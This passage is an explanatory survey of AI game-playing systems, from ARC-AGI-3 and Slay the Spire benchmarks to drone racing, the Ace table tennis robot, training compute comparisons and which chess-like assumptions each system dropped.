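Part of the rise came from better models and part from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Another version, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows too long. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

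The standard scores for the three most recent models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Best score with any harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

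The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Memory therefore mattered more than extra reasoning. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember why they pressed the last key. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

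ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It did so by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and planning with them. The run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game.

Other developers have built agents that do this explicitly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one, by Sergey Rodionov, that writes a Python program to imitate the game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. It scored 99% on the easier public games for $400. Another, by Ryan Brown, scored 99.9% by requiring any proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent takes another action. *Schema* (2026) applies the same general approach to all 183 levels of the public games. The resulting program serves the same purpose as MuZero's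 dynamics function, but people can read it, and the agent can write it using only the actions of a single game.

### Are the games really unfamiliar?

Although the private games are new, *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of similar ones, and suggests that something like this happened with the foundation's two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' number code for colours, in which 3 means green, although its instructions didn't mention the code. The foundation deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model trained this way would still have to discover each game's rules, but it could predict fairly well what kind of rules to look for.

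A low score can also mean that a game is hard even for players who know its rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), a separate set of discovery games, tests for this by comparing play with and without the rules. One of its games remained unbeaten even when players had the rules. *DiG-bench* also rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text to reduce the role of vision, but the copies are inexact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

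On ARC-AGI-3, the best models have clearly overtaken typical people at working out small, unfamiliar puzzle games. It is less clear whether they are superhuman, because a game that nobody has played has no experts, and ten members of the public are a poor guide to how well the best first-time player would do. The scoring formula also limits the credit for beating the human baseline, so a score of 100% doesn't measure the size of the lead. None of the games tests a model against a skilled opponent who is also learning the rules.

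### Slay the Spire and its sequel

Slay the Spire is a commercial single-player card game. The player fights a series of enemies with cards drawn from a deck, improves the deck between fights, and starts over after a defeat. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on this game and its sequel in a benchmark called SpireClimb. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen reported that leading models, which could barely beat the original game a few months earlier, now won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

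These results are weak evidence about unknown rules. The original game was one of the most popular independent games of the past decade, and players have written about it at length online. The cards also have their effects written on them, so a player has to learn good strategy more than hidden rules.

Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026, but it is not wholly unfamiliar. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, an account of an early trial of Claude on the game, ndwang notes that the sequel keeps the original's basic structure while adding characters, cards and mechanics. Randall, in *After close to 140 hours with it*, considers it a true sequel, while a colleague at PC Gamer thought it closer to a remake. The newsletter writer Bayjinger found that many of the best players had spent a thousand hours on the original and thought their experience carried over quite directly. A model that has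 read years of advice about the original would presumably benefit in the same way.

At the hardest setting, the models still lose at least four out of five runs, and no comparison with leading players has shown that they are superhuman at either game.

Epoch AI has also used a much less familiar game, Earthborne Rangers, to test whether models improve with practice. It prefers obscure games because they are less likely to be in a model's training data. The tested part takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of attempts. In early experiments, the models' scores stayed roughly flat however often they played. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has found that leading models play at a human level, scoring above the median human on average and occasionally matching the top human players.

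### A new rulebook for every game

Programs in general game playing, a field that dates from the late 1960s, receive a game's complete rules but have little time to prepare, whereas MuZero had unlimited practice but no rulebook.

From 2005 to 2016, researchers held an annual competition at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The organisers wrote each game in a formal language that specified the starting position, the legal moves and the goal. The competing programs had to read this description and play without human help. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won three times.

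Programmers could not include advice about particular games because they did not know which ones would come up. Many programs therefore relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which can judge a move by rollouts like those used in backgammon, often with random moves. Random rollouts require only the rules, but they give a crude estimate of a position's value. The competition ranked programs against one another, so winning it did not show superhuman play.

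AlphaZero later used one learning method for three games, but it needed a separately trained network for each. A program that can learn many games therefore can't necessarily play a new one well without training on it first.

### Changing the rules on a trained program

Suppose stalemate in chess, now a draw, became a win for the player who forces it. A programmer could update AlphaZero's simulator in minutes, and its search would then score every stalemate it reached correctly. But its network would still score many endings as draws, because they were draws in all its training games. The search would misjudge positions wherever it stopped before the stalemate and relied on the network.

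Nobody can add a rule to MuZero by editing its learned functions, so it would have to play more games under the new rules before even its search reflected them.

In 2020, DeepMind researchers and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik used AlphaZero to study nine altered versions of chess, including one with the stalemate change and one without castling. They trained the program from scratch for each version. The resulting programs are probably far stronger than any person, but the researchers did not test them against people. They were studying how the changes affected the game.

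Programs can avoid retraining if their developers foresee the rule changes. KataGo trained on several scoring rules and board sizes, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input, so it can switch between them from game to game. This prepares it only for the kinds of rules it trained on. When updates changed Dota 2 in ways OpenAI had not planned for, the developers had to modify OpenAI Five's network and continue training.

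All these changes happened between games, and the developers knew about them. As of early December 2026, no program is known to have played at a superhuman level in a game whose rules change partway through without warning. An agent that writes out the rules as a program might adapt better to such a change than MuZero, because it could detect a failed prediction and rewrite the relevant line. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this directly, since its later levels build on the mechanics of earlier ones instead of replacing them.

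## Games played in the physical world

Although MuZero searched with an approximate model of each game, it trained on the game itself. Almost every program described so far had that advantage, because a board game or video game behaves the same way in training as in a match. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes this as practice in "an exact replica of the testing conditions". Physical sports have no such replica, because a simulator can only approximate how air slows a ball, how a motor responds as its battery drains, or what a camera records at high speed.

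### Crossing the gap

Small errors in a simulator can matter a lot. Suppose a simulator gets a drone's acceleration wrong by 1 metre per second squared. After one second, the real drone will be ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5 metres from its simulated position. The gates in a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi had openings 1.5 metres wide, so a drone aiming for the centre had less than 0.75 metres to spare on either side.

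A program can correct its course if it detects the error in time, but its sensors are also imperfect and slow. Time is continuous in a physical sport, so a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 0.8 metres during a 40-millisecond delay.

Engineers have three main ways to deal with these errors:

- They can measure how the real machine differs from the simulator, then add those differences to the simulator.
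- They can vary the simulator's physics at random during training, so that the program learns to cope with a range of machines that should include the real one.
- They can build faster and more accurate sensors, which leave less for the program to predict.

### Swift

In drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show the view from a camera on their drone, and steer it through a series of gates. Kaufmann and colleagues, at the University of Zurich, built an autonomous racing drone called Swift, using the first of these methods:

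1. They trained a neural network in simulation for 100 million steps. It earned rewards for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view, and a penalty for crashing. This took 50 minutes on a workstation with one consumer graphics card.
2. They flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while motion-capture cameras around the track recorded its exact position.
3. They compared these recordings with the simulator's predictions and the drone's own estimates of its position.
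4. They added the differences to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps.

The errors in the drone's predicted motion were mostly consistent, so the researchers corrected its simulated acceleration with

*a* = *a*ₛᵢₘ(*s*, *c*) + *a*ᵣₑₛ(*s*, *c*)

where *s* is the drone's state, *c* is the commanded thrust, and *a*ᵣₑₛ is the error found in the five most similar moments of real flight. The errors in its estimated position were more random, so for those the researchers fitted a statistical model that could generate many plausible errors.

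The simulator was far from exact, but training without one would have been impractical. If each step lasted a hundredth of a second, the first stage of training would have taken more than 11 days of continuous flight and involved many crashes.

Swift raced three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates, after they had practised there for a week. The first to complete three laps won:

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
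|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races. A pilot exactly as good as its opponents would win at least that many 21% of the time. Swift also had the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and in only two was it slower than the human.

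Swift was therefore human-level. It was usually faster, but it could not recover from a crash, which people can sometimes do. It also took no account of its opponent, so it flew just as aggressively when it was well ahead.

The drones had the same weight and propulsion, but Swift responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and had motion sensors that measured the drone's acceleration. The human pilots had a faster camera, which captured 120 images a second compared with Swift's 30.

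### Racing on someone else's track

Swift used only its onboard sensors during races, but its developers had needed motion capture on the same track to correct the simulator. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) tested a drone on a track where motion capture was never available. A human champion beat it, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds to the drone's 5.60.

The researchers' drone followed a precomputed path instead of using a network trained by trial and error. To allow for errors in their model, they planned the path as if the drone could produce only 3.8 times its weight in thrust, although it could produce about 7 times. An inexact model can therefore slow a drone down even when it doesn't cause a crash.

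A team from Delft University of Technology improved on Swift's result when it won a drone racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. According to TU Delft, the organisers, unlike those of Swift's races, were independent of the researchers and controlled both the drones and the track. They allowed each autonomous drone only one camera and no external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system.

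The Delft team relied mainly on randomization, typically varying the drone's simulated properties, such as drag and motor strength, by up to 40% or 50% during training. In the fastest real flight, the measured forces sometimes differed from the basic model's predictions by more than 30%, but the drone stayed under control.

In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated tests, a network trained with randomization could not finish a lap under realistic conditions. MonoRace shows that the failure was specific to that version of the method. The systems differ in too many other ways to show which approach is better.

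Randomization didn't cover everything. Sharp turns pushed the drone's accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the false readings caused several crashes. The team fixed this by using their model's predicted accelerations whenever the sensor overloaded. They also had to recalibrate the camera after crashes and repairs by comparing where the gates appeared in its images with where they should have appeared.

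The drone needed a map of the gates for that comparison, so it did not have to discover the course as it flew. However, Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* says that MonoRace had no preloaded map.

MonoRace beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its opponents did not finish. MonoRace won the final, although neither drone finished. The fastest human time in the published heats was 19.14 seconds, so MonoRace was clearly faster. Three heats are too few to show that it was reliable enough to beat the best pilots consistently, since an equally good competitor would win all three one time in eight.

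### A human wins the rematch

Minchan Kim, a South Korean world champion, won the next championship, in January 2026, by five heats to four against a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, where Bosello and colleagues also work. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

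Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the drone's team, said unfamiliar lighting could affect its camera and turbulence from a nearby drone could make it lose control. Guido de Croon of the Delft team had said earlier, when Swift's results came out, that a drone would have to cope with wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other drones before it could beat people in any racing environment, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*.

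MonoRace could not detect other drones, and in a separate race among four autonomous drones it flew into one while lapping the others. Against one human at a time, a racing drone can mostly treat the course as a time trial. Racing drones no longer need an exact simulator, but they have hardly had to deal with an opponent's decisions.

Autonomous drones race at human level and are often faster than the champions, but no series of races has shown that they are superhuman. Full-sized autonomous racing cars are further behind, still a few seconds slower than human drivers around a circuit, according to *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026).

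### How Ace plays table tennis

Table tennis is a harder test because every shot depends on the opponent's last one. The ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second and spin more than 160 times a second, and the spin changes its flight and bounce. According to an announcement by Sony AI (2026), the research division that built the robot Ace, earlier robots mostly rallied cooperatively, and none got beyond amateur level in competition.

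Ace has a custom-built arm with eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes the sensors that guide it. Nine ordinary cameras locate the ball 200 times a second. Three event cameras, which record only changes in brightness, measure the ball's spin through moving mirrors and telephoto lenses. The control network can adjust the arm's movement 1,000 times a second.

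Sony trained this network by trial and error in simulation, starting from situations recorded in human play. As with AlphaStar, the part of the system that judged the network's progress during training had extra information. This part received the exact state of the simulated game, while the network itself, which controlled the arm, received only realistic sensor readings.

Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) says that the trained network needed no further adjustment on the real robot. The developers did, however, adjust the simulator extensively, revising both its ordinary physics equations and its learned corrections as they collected data from real matches.

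Stronger opponents exposed errors in the simulator that weaker ones had not. For example, it overestimated how much air resistance slowed very fast shots, so some smashes that landed on the simulated table flew past the end of the real one. The developers therefore had to keep finding better human players to find and fix such errors.

### Ace against elite and professional players

In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, winning one game across the two. According to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a summary of the research paper, the elite players had each played for more than ten years and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. The robot returned more than 75% of shots with spin of up to about 72 rotations a second. The fastest-spinning shots can have more than twice that spin.

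In December 2025, Ace beat a professional for the first time, and between February and April 2026 it played eight more. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports the results:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | No |
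| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight players, but its record was much better against the women than against the men. The matches were also short, best of three games, and some games ended 11–10, without the two-point lead that international rules require.

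The players were also new to Ace, which probably helped it. Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, said she could normally guess what an opponent expected, but could not do this with the robot.

Ace plays at a professional level, but it is not superhuman. Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. Sony's chief AI scientist, Peter Stone, acknowledged in April 2026 that "some people are still better than this system".

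### Skill or hardware?

Ace's hardware lets it react much faster than a person. Its total delay from seeing the ball to acting is 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves 0.4 metres before Ace can react and 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table, before an elite player can. A person must therefore start responding to a fast shot before seeing much of its flight, while Ace can observe more of the flight first.

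Ace's cameras also replace part of a human skill by measuring spin directly from several positions around the court. Good players learn to judge spin from the opponent's stroke and the movement of the ball.

Fast external cameras don't by themselves make table tennis easy for robots. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) describes a competition for humanoid robots that relied on ten high-speed cameras around the table. The organisers still considered seeing the ball, predicting its path and hitting it cleanly the main challenges. Those robots had to move whole humanoid bodies, so the comparison doesn't isolate Ace's skill.

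Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals did but could not match their highest spin, so it did not simply overpower them. Hirano was most impressed by its consistency in long rallies. Its network had learned to turn good measurements into accurate shots, which is a skill even if the measurements are better than a person's.

Ace's tactics were simpler. For the 2026 matches, Sony trained one network to aim left, right or down the middle with topspin, backspin or no particular spin, nine kinds of shot in all. The robot varied these during a match to be less predictable, much as a player using a mixed strategy does. Stone said that the published system mostly learned how to hit the ball, and that tactics and planning over a whole match could still improve.

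It's unclear how much of the robot's improvement between 2025 and 2026 came from skill, because Sony changed almost everything at once. It roughly doubled the size of the control network, trained it on shots from stronger players and rewarded it for moving into position early. It also improved the simulator, fitted stronger motors, removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds.

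A fairer test of skill would delay Ace's sensor readings by about another 200 milliseconds or restrict it to cameras on the robot itself. Sony has reported no such match. The results so far show that the whole machine can beat professionals, but not that it makes better decisions than they do.

### What the simulator still had to provide

Swift, MonoRace and Ace all dropped the assumption that the game practised is exactly the game played, in training as well as at play, since none of them learned in an exact copy of the real sport. But they still needed a simulator accurate enough for most of what they learned to work in reality, and real flights or matches to reveal the simulator's errors.

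The rules and scoring were still as definite as those of chess. A drone had to pass known gates in a known order, and table tennis had fixed rules for serving, scoring and winning. The developers could therefore reward a program in simulation for what would count as success in the real contest. They were mostly uncertain about how air, balls, motors and sensors would behave, which they could measure repeatedly under similar conditions.

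## What each relaxation cost

Dropping another assumption doesn't always take more computation. Swift did without the exact simulator that AlphaStar still relied on, yet its first stage of training took 50 minutes on one workstation, while AlphaStar's league occupied 384 TPUs for 44 days.

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of thousands of AI models. The figures for Ataraxos and the Generals.io program are upper limits, based on how long their chips ran and each chip's maximum speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Team size is the number of authors on the main paper, which is only a rough guide. The last column gives the number of years between beginner-level and superhuman programs in the same game, according to AI Impacts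 (2020), a project that researches the future of AI. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Assumption dropped | Training compute (FLOP) | Authors | Human games used | Years to superhuman play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1992) | No chance events | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1 | None | Not shown |
| Deep Blue (1997) | None | — | — | For openings | 49 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | None | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 20 | Yes | Over 30 |
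| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 17 | None | Over 30 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 13 | None | 49 (chess), over 30 (Go) |
| DeepStack (2017) | Perfect information | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 | None | Not shown |
| Libratus (2017) | Perfect information | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 2 | None before the match | — |
| Pluribus (2019) | Perfect information, two players | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 | None | — |
| MuZero (2019) | Exact rules during search | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ (apparently Atari only) | 12 | None | 49 (chess), over 30 (Go) |
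| AlphaStar (2019) | Perfect information, alternating turns | 1.1 × 10²³ | 42 | 971,000 | Not shown |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Perfect information, alternating turns | 6.7 × 10²² | 25 | None | Not shown |
| DeepNash (2022) | Perfect information | — | 34 | None | Not shown |
| Cicero (2022) | Two players, alternating turns | — | — | 125,261 | Not shown |
| Swift (2023) | Exact simulator, alternating turns | — | — | None | Not shown |
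| Ataraxos (2025) | Perfect information | Under 1.1 × 10²² | 6 | None | — |
| Generals.io program (2026) | Perfect information, alternating turns | Under 2.4 × 10²¹ | 3 | None | — |

### Why the prices are hard to compare

Epoch AI considers its "Confident" compute estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, its "Likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and its "Speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. If two estimates could each be wrong by a factor of 10, the ratio between them could be wrong by a factor of 100.

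They also don't all count the same work. Epoch AI's table gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, but Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, an earlier Epoch AI report, put it above 10²³, more than 150 times as many. The lower figure seems to leave out the self-play games. AlphaGo Zero's network took about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations to evaluate one position, and learning from a position takes about three times as many. DeepMind updated the network 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time:

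3.1 × 10⁶ × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰

This matches the lower estimate. But the program also played 29 million games against itself, evaluating about 1,600 positions for every move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that comes to

29 × 10⁶ × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

Playing the games therefore took nearly 500 times as much computing as learning from them. With both included, AlphaGo Zero, which dropped none of the assumptions of chess, used at least as much computing as AlphaStar is estimated to have used. AlphaZero's figure is probably too low as well, because it leaves out the computing used to play the games.

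Even with perfect figures, the table would not show how much computation it took to drop each assumption. The games also differ in size, and Go is far larger than two-player limit hold'em. Chips have also improved enormously. A single H100 could in principle do all the arithmetic in Epoch AI's estimate for TD-Gammon in about a fiftieth of a second.

Computing budgets also depended on what a laboratory could spend. Tesauro had a workstation, while DeepMind belonged to a company that made its own chips. Rahman and colleagues' list, which runs to early 2024, has no game-playing programs above 10²³ operations after 2021, when language models came to dominate training at that scale. University researchers built Ataraxos and the Generals.io program on much smaller budgets.

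Several of these totals are for systems that fell short of superhuman play. AlphaStar's total covers training a Grandmaster-level StarCraft II player, and nobody knows how much it would take to train one that reliably beats the champions.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Comparing two programs that the same researchers built for similar games avoids some of these problems. Brown and Sandholm built both Libratus, which played one opponent, and Pluribus, which played five. PSC reports that Libratus used about 15 million core hours to develop its strategies, while Pluribus used 12,400, about 1/1,200 as many.

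Epoch AI's estimates put Pluribus's training compute at about 1/8,300 of Libratus's, a much larger gap than the one in core hours. Dividing the estimates by each program's core hours gives about 10 billion operations a second on each core for Libratus, but only 1.5 billion for Pluribus. Both programs trained on the Bridges supercomputer, so their cores are unlikely to have differed that much, and core hours are the better guide.

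A ratio of 1,200 still exaggerates the reduction in computing time, because the figure for Pluribus covers a single run of the finished method, whereas the 15 million core hours for Libratus probably include experiments. Libratus's final blueprint took about 6 million core hours, around 480 times as many as Pluribus's. Libratus also needed 50 of the supercomputer's nodes during play, while Pluribus needed one.

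Pluribus needed so much less computation mainly because it used a different method, looking only a few actions ahead instead of solving the rest of the hand. Better chips can't explain a reduction that large on the same supercomputer. Pluribus also had an easier goal. It only had to win, and the evidence that it did is weaker, while Libratus aimed for something close to an equilibrium. It also helped that Brown and Sandholm already knew a lot about poker programs by then, partly from building Libratus.

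Their earlier program, Claudico, lost to professionals. Libratus then won with at least five times as much computing, according to figures in Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017). The extra computing probably helped Libratus, but its method had changed too, and Pluribus later won a larger game with a tiny fraction of the computing either program used.

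Computing power can also replace specialist knowledge. In 2020 Facebook researchers built ReBeL, a poker program with much less built-in knowledge of the game. According to NVIDIA's *Facebook's AI Model Outmatches Competitors in Poker*, training used 720 V100 graphics chips in 90 machines and about 4.5 billion training examples. ReBeL beat top human opposition at two-player hold'em, as Libratus had. Pluribus needed little computing power partly because its designers knew which parts of poker a program could safely simplify, and someone starting on an unfamiliar game would not have that knowledge.

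### DeepNash and Ataraxos

Stratego allows a comparison between two teams playing exactly the same game. Ataraxos used 16 H100 chips for seven days and four for another four days:

(16 × 7 + 4 × 4) × 24 = 3,072 H100-hours

DeepNash trained on 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months, or between 1.5 and 2.2 million node-hours, and did not become superhuman. Ataraxos trained on a different kind of chip, so dollars are a better measure for comparing the two. Sokota and colleagues estimate that Ataraxos's self-play training cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's.

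Ataraxos also needed only about 1/100 as many training examples. If the total cost fell by a factor of 500 and the number of examples by a factor of 100, the cost per example fell by a factor of about 5. That factor of 5 includes everything that made training on each example faster or cheaper, such as better chips and the custom simulator. Most of the saving therefore came from learning more from each example, an improvement in method.

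The comparison leaves out the cost of finding that method. Most published training costs leave this out too, including those in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which cover only the final run. But adding it would not reverse the result. The final run cost less than $8,000, so even 100 full-length trials would have cost under $800,000, about a quarter of the lowest estimate for DeepNash's final run.

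Sokota and colleagues could also learn from DeepNash. Later teams often need less computing because they can build on earlier work. OpenAI's retrained Dota 2 program, for example, needed a fifth of the original's computing and was stronger.

Both comparisons suggest that a large budget can't make up for the wrong method, but they don't show that money is unimportant. Nobody knows whether DeepNash would have become superhuman with ten times as much training, and nobody has matched AlphaStar in StarCraft II on a small budget. Poker and Stratego also have short rules that a small team can turn into a fast simulator.

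### Work that doesn't show up as computing

A fast simulator takes skilled work to build. Straka and colleagues rewrote their Generals.io simulator, and the new version ran 78 times faster than the previous one on the same 64-thread machine. Moving it to a graphics chip made it about 63 times faster again, so it could simulate in an hour what would have taken the old one almost seven months. They also wrote 145 tests to check that every rule worked correctly.

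Even short rules can be awkward to program. When Ataraxos searches from the middle of a game, its simulator must apply Stratego's rule against endless chasing to the real moves that led there. Sokota and colleagues had to write special code for this.

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are large commercial programs that DeepMind and OpenAI could not easily rewrite, so both companies ran the original games on huge numbers of processors, about 50,000 CPU cores in AlphaStar's case. A small laboratory could not have afforded that, no matter how good its learning method was.

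Human game records are another easily overlooked requirement, and the players did most of the work of producing them. If the 971,000 StarCraft II games that AlphaStar imitated lasted ten minutes each, they contain more than 300,000 hours of human play, counting both players. Cicero depended on messages that people had typed over many years on a hobby website. No laboratory could quickly produce records like these for a contest that nobody has recorded.

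Programs that use no human games can still depend on people. Sandholm told PSC that Libratus learned from the rules of poker alone, but its designers chose the bet sizes in its blueprint by looking at those that earlier leading programs commonly used. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* describes how its professional opponents also guided its overnight repairs by finding its weaknesses.

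Other developers saved work by making the game smaller or the program's task easier. The table doesn't distinguish OpenAI Five's restricted version of Dota 2 from the full game, although the program would have had to learn new abilities and face new combinations of heroes with each hero added.

Expert players also helped the teams behind AlphaStar, DeepNash and Cicero. Experts can spot mistakes that don't show up in a win rate, but DeepNash's record shows that having an expert on the team isn't enough.

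### New methods or more computing

Handling chance took very little new work beyond averaging over dice rolls. Long games with very short turns mostly required more computing, plus speed limits to keep the contest fair. Adding rivals who each play alone, as in six-player poker, also took little new work once Pluribus could search without reaching the end of the hand.

MuZero is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment. It played AlphaZero's board games at least as well as AlphaZero did, but without using the exact rules during search. Doing without them had almost no downside in games where a program can practise without limit.

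Hidden information was different because the methods used in chess could not handle it, even with more computing power. Researchers needed new theory to find equilibria and search safely in poker, and further new methods for Stratego, which has much more hidden information.

Playing with human partners required human data. More self-play would only have made DORA better at its own conventions, so Diplodocus needed records of human play, and Cicero also needed human conversations.

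In physical games, developers also had to measure the simulator's errors. Swift's developers needed real drone flights to do this, and Sony had to keep finding stronger table tennis players. Faster chips can't shorten those flights or supply those players.

### How long people waited

Waiting time is another measure of difficulty, and surprisingly it was shortest for StarCraft, the game that drops the most assumptions. StarCraft programs took only about 21 years to reach a high professional level, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) finds that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman. Go took more than 30 years, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), and AI Impacts gives a similar figure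 for draughts.

Part of the explanation is that the StarCraft programs hadn't reached superhuman level by the end of the period. Korzekwa labels the period "Beginner to superhuman" in his table but claims only professional level in the text, based on the early AlphaStar that beat Komincz in 2018. The period also spans two games, starting with the original StarCraft in 1998 and ending with StarCraft II.

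For the other games, the number of years depends on where the count begins and ends. For chess, AI Impacts starts in 1957, with a program rated at beginner level on one unsourced graph. It ends 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902, compared with 2851 for Kasparov, the highest-rated human. Ending with Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would shorten the span to 40 years. For Go, Grace could establish only that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. Counting from the first Go program, in 1968, to 2017 also gives 49 years.

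More importantly, the waits began at different times. Chess programmers started with the computers of the 1950s and had to invent much of the field. Computers were far faster by the time anyone wrote a StarCraft program, and AlphaStar's designers could also borrow self-play and neural networks from work on other games. A long wait may therefore reflect when people started more than how hard the game was.

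AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists no comparable study of poker, Stratego or Diplomacy. It is easier to compare the shorter interval between a program's first serious challenge to leading players and the arrival of a superhuman program. Two-player no-limit poker took two years, from Claudico's defeat in 2015 to Libratus's win. Stratego took three years, from DeepNash to Ataraxos. Chess took nine years if Rybka counts as the first superhuman program. No superhuman program has appeared for StarCraft II in the seven years since AlphaStar, or for Diplomacy in the four years since Cicero.

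The poker and Stratego intervals were short because researchers kept working on those games. DeepMind largely stopped improving AlphaStar after 2019, so the seven years since are a poor measure of how hard StarCraft II is.

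## Assumptions that no superhuman player has dropped

Programs may yet become superhuman at StarCraft II and Diplomacy, but even those games have a lot in common with chess. The table below shows which of five chess assumptions each of the main systems dropped. "Play" means the system dropped the assumption only during play, and "Training" means it dropped it in training as well.

| System | Level | Two opposed sides | No chance events | Perfect information | Alternating turns | Exact simulator |
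|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Superhuman | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| MuZero | Superhuman (board games) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped in search only |
| TD-Gammon | Human-level | Kept | Training | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Libratus | Superhuman | Kept | Training | Play | Kept | Kept |
| Pluribus | Probably superhuman | Training | Training | Play | Kept | Kept |
| Obscuro | Superhuman | Kept | Kept | Play | Kept | Kept |
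| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Superhuman | Kept | Kept | Play | Kept | Kept |
| Generals.io program | Superhuman | Kept | Kept | Training | Training | Kept |
| AlphaStar | Human-level | Kept | Kept | Play | Training | Kept |
| OpenAI Five | Human-level (17 heroes) | Kept | Training | Training | Training | Kept |
| Diplodocus | Human-level | Training | Kept | Kept | Training | Kept |
| Cicero | Human-level | Training | Kept | Play | Training | Kept for the board, not for conversation |
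| Ace | Human-level | Kept | Kept | Play | Training | Training |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The chance column excludes random draws that only set up a game, such as who plays White or which map comes up in Generals.io, and StarCraft II's tiny random variations in firing speed. Unpredictable physics counts under the simulator instead. The video games still paused for the networks during training, so "Training" under alternating turns means only that both sides acted at once. Ataraxos gets "Play" for perfect information because its belief network was trained on the true identities of the hidden pieces.

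No system in the table drops more than three of the five assumptions outright, and every superhuman system relied on an exact simulator. Ace learned without an exact simulator, but it isn't superhuman.

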